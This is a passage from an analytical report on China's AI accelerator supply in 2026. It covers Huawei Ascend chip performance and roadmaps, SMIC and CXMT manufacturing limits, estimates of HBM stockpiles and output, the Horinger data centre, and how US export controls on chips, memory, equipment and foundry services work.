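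Huawei also designed the models to suit its chips. Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network bandwidth, so for Pangu Ultra MoE Huawei simulated several designs and favoured wider layers, which do more arithmetic on each piece of data. It also chose matrix sizes that keep the chip's matrix unit busy. For Pangu Pro MoE it reduced communication by spreading each set of experts over only two chips, one of several changes that together raised utilisation by 35 per cent in relative terms (from 20 to 27 per cent, for example). An outside developer with a model designed for Nvidia's chips would have to redesign it or accept lower utilisation.

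Nvidia's chips also fall far short of their peak in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady utilisation of 21 per cent on B300s with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, so each chip did about 470 trillion useful operations a second. An Ascend 910C would need 60 per cent utilisation to do as much. If it also reached 21 per cent, a developer would need nearly three 910Cs to replace each B300.

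The best-known attempt by an outside developer to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Since then, Huawei has brought out the 950DT, designed partly for training, and DeepSeek has adapted many of its tools. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

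Chinese analysts cited by 中财网 say that, for now, inference runs on Ascend chips and training on Nvidia's, a split that officials have encouraged. This still helps training, because each Nvidia chip that an Ascend replaces in inference can be used for training instead. On the published evidence, Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's for serving models adapted to them, but they are not yet proven for frontier training outside Huawei.

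### Roadmaps and the gap with Nvidia

Huawei has delivered its chips roughly on time, and in September 2026 it moved up the schedule for some later ones. Its large systems have so far been smaller than planned.

| | Plan in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter of 2026, 128 GB | in volume production in the first quarter; one card has 112 GB |
| Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter of 2026, 144 GB | in use at DeepSeek; Epoch AI assumes 96 GB for chips shipped in 2026 |
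| Atlas 950 system | 8,192 chips, fourth quarter of 2026 | 1,024-chip machine shown in July; Ascend 950 systems in commercial use |
| Ascend 960 | fourth quarter of 2027 | 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027, 960PR in the third |
| Ascend 960 system | 15,488 chips, fourth quarter of 2027 | 4,096 chips, third and fourth quarters of 2027 |

The 4,096-chip system will do up to 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*). The system in the 2025 plan was to do 30 quintillion, and Huawei may still build that larger system. Some press reports overstate how many Ascend 950 systems are in use. Wallstreetcn puts the number at more than 1,000, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) attributes that figure to systems with the older 910C.

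The case that the gap is closing rests mainly on memory and the new schedule. The 960DT is due to have 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It would match the B300's capacity and exceed its bandwidth a little over two years after Nvidia's first Blackwell chips. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what observers expected.

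Epoch AI argues that the gap is widening. It expects Nvidia's lead in 4-bit arithmetic to grow from about 7 times with the B300 to 17.5 times with Rubin. But the 17.5 figure is based on comparing a new Nvidia chip with an Ascend that Huawei is about to replace. The next table adds the 960DT, using the speed of 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second from Huawei's 2025 roadmap.

| | Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
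|---|---|---|
| B300 against 950DT | about 7 times | 2 times |
| Rubin against 950DT | 17.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Rubin against 960DT | about 9 times | 2.3 times |

If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's lead will be only slightly larger in 2027 than it was with the B300. Nvidia may also fall short of its roadmap. Epoch AI cites reports that the densest Rubin Ultra racks will not arrive until 2028 and that Nvidia may give the chip much less memory than planned.

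Huawei's longer-term outlook is worse because of how its chips are made. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC's next process is due to increase that density by only about 20 per cent, so Huawei would have to get most of the fourfold increase it plans between the Ascend 950 and 970 from larger dies or more dies per package. Both make manufacturing faults more expensive. Epoch AI expects the 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to approach the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

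Huawei is responding with LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic. It is trying the technique on phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic from a much denser TSMC process in its Feynman generation, due in 2028.

Stacking is easier to start with phone chips because they are small. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only about 35 per cent of dies the size of the Ascend 950's, around 400 square millimetres, would work, and both dies would work in only 12 per cent of pairs. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, but it would still have to power and cool two layers of a chip that uses hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

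## How many accelerators China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Only about 240,000 of them will contain Chinese-made HBM, so the number of accelerators China can make depends on how much of each chip has to be Chinese.

### Three depths of self-sufficiency

A country is self-sufficient in accelerators if it can keep making them after foreign supply stops. There are three depths:

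- **Chinese design.** A Chinese company designs the chip but may buy every part of it abroad.
- **Chinese manufacture.** Plants in China also make the logic dies and the memory, and package them.
- **Chinese equipment and materials.** The plants also run on Chinese machines, wafers and chemicals.

A company that has only the design must stop production when its stock of foreign parts runs out, usually within months. A plant with foreign machines can continue for years, but it can't easily expand, and its output falls if nobody services the machines. A cut-off would make no difference only at the third depth.

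The 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, is a Chinese design. But when the research firm TechInsights took one apart, it found logic dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US controls of 2020. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say they believe TSMC also made the switches that link Huawei's accelerators and the general-purpose processors that work alongside them.

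| | Logic dies | Memory | Machines in the plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | TSMC and SMIC | Samsung and SK Hynix | foreign |
| Ascend 950PR | SMIC | probably CXMT, not true HBM | largely foreign |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC | mostly CXMT, some smuggled HBM | largely foreign |

Even when the Ascend 950 uses Chinese memory, its production depends on foreign equipment. SMIC makes its wafers with older ASML lithography machines, and the memory maker CXMT relies on equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Epoch AI's list of the main suppliers of die-stacking tools includes no Chinese company. But Chinese alternatives are appearing. The equipment maker Naura presented a bonding machine in March 2026, and Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier.

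### Logic dies from SMIC

SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to expose the finest layers of a chip several times. A layer that needs four exposures occupies a lithography machine for about four times as long as a layer that needs one. Epoch AI expects this method to take SMIC no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei made its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400. The table shows the estimated saving, using the defect rate from Epoch AI's phone-chip example and assuming that 80 per cent of packaged chips work. SMIC's real yields may be quite different.

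| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on a 300-millimetre wafer | about 80 | about 140 |
| Dies that work | 18% | 35% |
| Finished accelerators per wafer | 6 | 20 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 4.5 | 10 |

At 20 accelerators per wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take 75,000 wafers a year, or about 6,250 a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for processes of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Huawei would therefore need about a tenth of SMIC's advanced wafers in 2026, or about a fifth if yields were half as good.

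That is hard to reconcile with reports that SMIC is running at full capacity. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, put its utilisation at 98 per cent (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). This figure is probably for the whole company. SMIC reported 97.3 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 per cent the quarter before (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026).

SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to 1.117 million 200-millimetre wafers a month. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area, so 60,000 of them count as 135,000, or 12 per cent of the total. The company could therefore report 97 per cent utilisation even if its advanced lines had spare capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that AI-related orders had grown faster than expected, but the examples Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution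 accelerates* were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, none of which is an accelerator.

The advanced lines may well be full too, with phone processors. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gives Ascends a fairly small share of these lines because small phone dies yield better and are better business. If the lines are full, SMIC could make more accelerators immediately, but only by making fewer phone chips. Huawei could spare some of its phone chips, and other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, get their processors from TSMC.

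Huawei is also building its own plants. It spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these plants together could out-produce SMIC as early as 2026, but have published no output figures to test this.

### Memory from CXMT

CXMT has moved quickly through the generations of HBM. In February 2026 AI Frontiers described it as making second-generation HBM, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016. By August it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation just before HBM4, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

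CXMT's yields are much further behind. *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30%* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October that CXMT would start regular HBM3E production within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips worked. SK Hynix's yield is about 70 per cent. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the early start to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing equipment. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production could start in 2027.

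Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that for the older HBM3, about 35 per cent of the DRAM dies work and 70 per cent of those survive stacking, so the overall yield is about 25 per cent (0.35 × 0.7). Twelve-layer stacks would have a lower yield than the eight-layer stacks in this estimate.

CXMT also gives HBM only a small part of its wafers. The table shows estimates by Wang and colleagues.

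| End of year | All DRAM, wafers a month | HBM, wafers a month | HBM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

CXMT has a strong commercial reason to keep its HBM share low. Like the three largest makers, it currently earns more per wafer from ordinary DRAM than from HBM. Ordinary DRAM brought in about 99 per cent of its revenue in 2025, and its operating margin was about 70 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Its listing prospectus allocates 29.5 billion yuan to wafer lines and DRAM research and does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect the HBM share to rise, because they assume the government will press for it. State investors own more than 30 per cent of the company.

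Better yields would raise CXMT's output more than the extra wafers planned for 2027. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70 per cent yield, it would get 2.8 times as many stacks from each wafer, whereas going from 30,000 to 55,000 wafers would multiply output by only 1.8.

Huawei designed the memory in its Ascend 950 and calls it its own, but AI Frontiers expects CXMT to make most of it, or Huawei to make it with partners. The 950DT has four memory stacks with a total bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, or 1 terabyte a second per stack, the same as in Nvidia's B300. Wang and colleagues explain that Huawei and CXMT can reach such speeds by departing from the industry's standard connection.

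Huawei can use fewer DRAM dies in each chip, although a custom design does not increase the supply of dies. Epoch AI thinks the 96-gigabyte 950DTs of 2026 have eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones, so the same number of dies would be enough for 50 per cent more accelerators.

### The foreign stockpile

Most Ascends so far have used foreign HBM that Chinese companies bought before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks:

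13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million accelerators

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that Huawei got every stack, put them all into 910Cs and lost none in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80 per cent of packaged chips worked. The rest of its calculation, converted here from gigabytes into stacks, runs as follows:

1. Huawei received 10.4 million stacks.
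2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 older 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With packaging losses, these took 7.6 million stacks.
3. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026 (2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8).

Epoch AI then raises the last figure to 430,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It calls this part of the estimate speculative. To estimate the amount smuggled, it treats the above-normal revenue of two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled HBM and converts that revenue to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 each.

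Huawei also had a reserve of logic dies. Patel and colleagues say it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US controls, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. In September 2025 they expected the dies to run out within nine months. Huawei can get replacement dies from SMIC, but CXMT cannot yet replace the HBM.

### Seven million dies or seven million stacks

AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese companies will produce about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to the H100. It assumes eight stacks per accelerator and a yield of 70 per cent:

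7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000

The sum works only if the 7 million are stacks. Seven million dies would make 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators.

The article calls the 7 million its own "best guess" and highly uncertain, so there is no earlier source that could show which word is wrong. Other estimates don't resolve the question either. Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million Chinese stacks for 2026, which is less than a third of the total under one reading and more than twice the total under the other. The 600,000-accelerator figure is therefore weak evidence, and anyone who quotes it should at least change "dies" to "stacks".

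### Estimates of output in 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends on the memory available for each type. The H100-equivalents below are calculated from its figures and add up to its total of 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 339,000 |
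| 950DT | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About 43 per cent of the computing capacity depends on foreign memory. The 950PR and 950DT have equal weight in this table, although the 950PR's slower memory makes it much less useful for generating text.

Other forecasts cover different parts of this total. Particle.news cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 accelerators, far fewer than Epoch AI's 1.5 million. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis for a total of over a million accelerators from Huawei and Cambricon.

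| Estimate for 2026 | What it covers | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | about 200,000–240,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| AI Frontiers | all of China, Chinese HBM only | about 600,000 | up to 600,000 |
| Particle.news | Huawei's 910C only | about 600,000 | about 470,000 |
| 3DTested | Huawei and Cambricon | over 1 million | no figure |
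| Epoch AI | Huawei, all memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The first two estimates give similar numbers of units, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. Both estimates also depend heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that each year's wafer figure is the rate reached in December and that it takes five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Without these two assumptions, its estimate for Chinese HBM would be four times as high.

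Patel and colleagues also predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They knew that Huawei could use slower memory but considered it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei nevertheless used it in the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's total.

Sales figures roughly support that total of 1.5 million. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That is a steep rise, but the 950DT only became available late in the year. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At 2025's average price of roughly $9,400 a chip, $12 billion equals about 1.3 million chips. The average price has probably fallen because the 950PR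 uses cheaper memory, so 1.5 million is possible but may be a little high.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

### Why output could fall in 2027

Huawei will have little or no stockpile left in 2027. Under Epoch AI's timing assumptions, about three and a half times as many Chinese HBM wafers will go into 2027's accelerators as into 2026's. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 to 70 per cent as Cambricon, Alibaba and others buy more. If yields don't change, Huawei would have enough HBM for nearly 800,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, or about 520,000 with 144 gigabytes each.

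| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 2026, Epoch AI's total | 880,000 |
| 2027, CXMT's yields unchanged | about 640,000–780,000 |
| 2027, CXMT's yields doubled | about 900,000–1,180,000 |

The rows for 2027 assume no smuggled HBM and another 750,000 chips like the 950PR. These estimates are rough, but they show that Huawei's output could fall even if CXMT more than triples its production of HBM wafers. Whether Huawei's output rises depends mostly on yields, smuggling and how many chips it can sell without HBM.

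The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic, arguing that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. A hundredfold increase from Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 88 million, close to what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. The claim is plausible only if it starts from a small part of Huawei's production, such as the chips with Chinese HBM.

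### Horinger and DeepSeek's order

Researchers can use satellite images to check where the chips end up. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They identified the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could use. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades showed which buildings were running.

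Four buildings have enough cooling for AI servers, and three were in operation. Cottier and Bye could not see the chips, so they assumed that each building held the models Huawei was selling four months before it opened. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which they rank as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

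The gap in electricity is smaller than the gap in compute. Horinger's operating AI buildings can use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger therefore has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but 7 per cent of its compute, or about 40 per cent as much compute per megawatt. The comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's large systems gave almost the same ratio, but the two results are only partly independent, because Cottier and Bye's chip count also depends on how much power each chip uses.

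A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 100 days on 145,000 H100s and about 180 days at Horinger, if the chips reached the same utilisation. The site is one of the largest in China, though Cottier and Bye think two others may match or slightly exceed it. It holds only about 11 per cent of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, so the comparison with Colossus 2 reflects how China spreads its chips more than how many it has. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028.

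DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The cluster would have about the same computing capacity as Horinger, roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, but nearly twice the memory bandwidth. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them.

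The order equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and its timing depends on Huawei's production. Ho told the Straits Times that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. He expects startups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from competitors that bought hardware earlier.

### The limit now and the next one

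In late 2026, memory supply limits how many accelerators that need HBM China can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if logic chips were the only constraint, about 17 to 20 times as many as Chinese HBM would allow. Chinese trade negotiators seem to have reached the same conclusion. In 2025 they asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

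The 950PR is the main difficulty for this view. It needs no HBM, so if SMIC had spare logic capacity, Huawei could make far more than 750,000 of them. Demand may be limiting production, because a chip that processes prompts is of limited use without others to generate the answers. Alternatively, SMIC's yields may be worse, or its advanced lines fuller, than outsiders estimate. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

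Logic may already be the tighter limit for other Chinese designers. TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders in November, and those designers now need wafers from SMIC, which has faced limits on expanding its output, according to AsiaOne. Packaging is less of a concern because Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience and are adding capacity for stacking memory.

CXMT's HBM lines are the new capacity most likely to change Huawei's position. AI Frontiers cites an analysis which found that CXMT probably has enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027, but will find it harder to expand after that. The planned 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 therefore depend on machines it may not yet own.

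If CXMT does reach that level, the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more than the shortage of memory. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's lead over Huawei's production with Chinese HBM into two parts:

lead in output = lead in usable HBM × lead in compute per gigabyte

In 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. In 2028, when Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, the product is 11 × 9, or about 100. Huawei could raise its compute per gigabyte by putting more logic in each accelerator, but then it would need many more wafers from SMIC.

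Epoch AI also works through an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than Nvidia's estimated output in 2026.

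## What US export controls restrict and what they have done

Chinese accelerator output is low partly because US rules keep foreign memory, chip-making machines and foundry services from Huawei and its suppliers. The rules act on five links in the supply chain. The concentration figures below come from the earlier calculations for each market.

| Link | Main threshold | Who has to apply it | Concentration of suppliers |
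|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | TPP of 4,800 | Nvidia, AMD and server makers | index about 4,200 |
| HBM | 2 GB/s per square millimetre | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | index about 3,900 |
| Chip-making equipment | type of machine and of plant | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and others | index 10,000 for extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Foundry services | processes of 16 nanometres and below | TSMC, Samsung and packaging companies | Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic |
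| Remote access | 12 million TPP in one data centre | data-centre owners and their chip suppliers | index 1,410 for cloud infrastructure |

BIS can supervise three memory makers far more easily than it can supervise the world's data-centre owners. Its efforts to control remote access rely on those owners' need to keep buying accelerators from a few American designers.

### How US law reaches goods made abroad

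Samsung makes HBM in South Korea, but it needs a licence from BIS to sell a stack to a Chinese company. The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over a product made abroad if its maker used certain American software, technology or machines. Chip makers outside China can hardly avoid using at least one of these, and a company that ships without a licence risks losing access to all three.

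BIS extended the rule in December 2024 so that it covers some chip-making equipment simply because the machine contains a chip made with American technology. AI Frontiers concludes that this covers effectively the whole supply chain outside China, although BIS exempted companies from several allied countries.

A second instrument is the Entity List, which names foreign companies that others may not supply without a licence. For some, the requirement also covers chips that foreign foundries make for them. BIS planned to extend the list to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries, but suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year in November 2025 as part of trade talks with China. A listed company could therefore keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

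### Finished accelerators

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering link speed and restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's 15,800. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, it also restricted chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their TPP per square millimetre of die is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is restricted if its die is smaller than about 270 square millimetres.

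Exporters need a licence to send a restricted chip to China, and until 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused to grant one. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, while the B300 exceeds both limits.

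BIS attached conditions to these licences. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China. Buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to American customers, so Nvidia could ship a million H200s to China only if it had shipped at least 2 million to customers in the United States. Chinese import policy kept H200 sales to China far below that limit.

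In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of some closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it in November 2026.

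The announcement left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS confirmed one of them on 31 May 2026, saying that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, but that Trump administration officials disputed whether this gap existed.

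Concentrated supply makes export controls easier to enforce because the United States has direct authority over Nvidia and AMD. This advantage shrinks once the chips are sold, since dealers and server makers in many countries can resell them.

### High-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) restricts HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which includes all modern HBM. A stack like those in the B300 carries 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it would have to cover at least 500 square millimetres to fall outside the rule, making it larger than either logic die in Huawei's Ascend 950.

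BIS can control HBM separately from accelerators because the makers sell it as finished stacks. It needs the cooperation of only three companies.

The control's weakness was that US officials signalled it for nine months before announcing it, then left another month before enforcing it. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in those nine months. Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before enforcement, about ten times the earlier monthly rate. These are outside analysts' estimates, and Samsung has not published such figures.

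The rule covered loose stacks of HBM but not HBM already built into a chip, and some intermediaries used this exemption to supply Chinese buyers. SemiAnalysis thinks that route has closed, because the revenues of the companies involved have returned to normal. AI Frontiers expects other kinds of diversion to continue as long as foreign memory is better and more plentiful than Chinese memory.

The stockpile delayed the control's effect by more than a year, but Huawei is now short of HBM. AI Frontiers recommended shorter notice for future rules, and in November 2026 BIS put its new rule into force three days after publishing the text.

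### Chip-making equipment

The equipment rules list types of machine and also restrict supplies to plants that make advanced chips, which for logic means roughly 16 nanometres and below. Most equipment has no single performance threshold. The December 2024 rule added a licence exception for less advanced plants so that American companies could keep selling equipment for older processes, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The rule also gave exporters eight new warning signs to look for in a transaction.

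The United States needs more help from other governments in controlling chipmaking equipment than in any other part of the supply chain. BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese companies, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, from its extended foreign direct product rule because their governments have their own controls. Those controls keep extreme-ultraviolet machines and the most advanced of the older lithography machines out of China, but allow sales of less advanced ones, which Chinese plants also use for their finest circuits.

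The treatment of CXMT shows how allies' interests limit the controls. When BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List in December 2024, it left CXMT out. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China. Japanese law also gives the government less power to restrict sales to a single company than the US government claims for itself. BIS considered listing CXMT in 2025 but appears to have dropped the idea for diplomatic reasons.

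The United States can therefore use a monopoly on a machine as leverage only if the government of the country that makes it agrees. The Dutch government supports the restrictions on extreme-ultraviolet machines, but it has not barred ASML from servicing machines already in China, a step AI Frontiers recommends. The December 2024 controls also left out equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies that makes taller HBM stacks possible.

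### Foundry services

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's accelerators can design its own and order them from TSMC. To prevent this, BIS first restricted named customers. In October 2023, for example, it listed 13 entities, consisting of two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries. Foundries have needed a licence to send them chips since then, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

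A list of restricted companies works only if the foundry knows who will get the chip, and Huawei still obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore put more of the burden of proof on manufacturers. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted accelerator unless it can show otherwise. It can do so by making the chip for an approved designer, or by checking the chip's computing power and other characteristics itself.

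The November 2026 rule removes much of the second option for Chinese customers. TSMC can no longer clear their advanced chips through its own checks and must treat them as restricted unless the customer has a US licence or an exception applies. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that the US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

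TSMC reacted within a day by halting affected orders for processes of 16 nanometres and below, two unnamed people told Reuters. Its Chinese customers can generally still order chips on 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders from subsidiaries in other countries.

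The suspensions are the best-documented effect of the new rule. TSMC declined to comment on them but confirmed that it would comply with the rule, and the Financial Times had separately reported that both TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments. The number of accelerators China will lose is less certain. Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and nobody has published the number of wafers involved.

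The presumption also affects chips unrelated to AI. Processes of 16 and 14 nanometres are about a decade old, and *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes the risk to chips for phones, televisions and cars. Their designers now have to prove that a product is harmless, which takes time even when it obviously is. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026) reports concern in South Korea about Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies, because the rule sharply cuts back a fast track for chips that go through approved packagers. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries, but the fast track also served ordinary designers in those countries.

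Outside China, TSMC and Samsung make nearly all the advanced chips that other companies design and order, so the two firms' compliance departments can close most of this route in days.

### Why renting accelerators abroad was legal

US export law traditionally covers the movement of goods, software and technology. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally buy thousands of B300s and rent them to a Chinese developer that was not allowed to import any.

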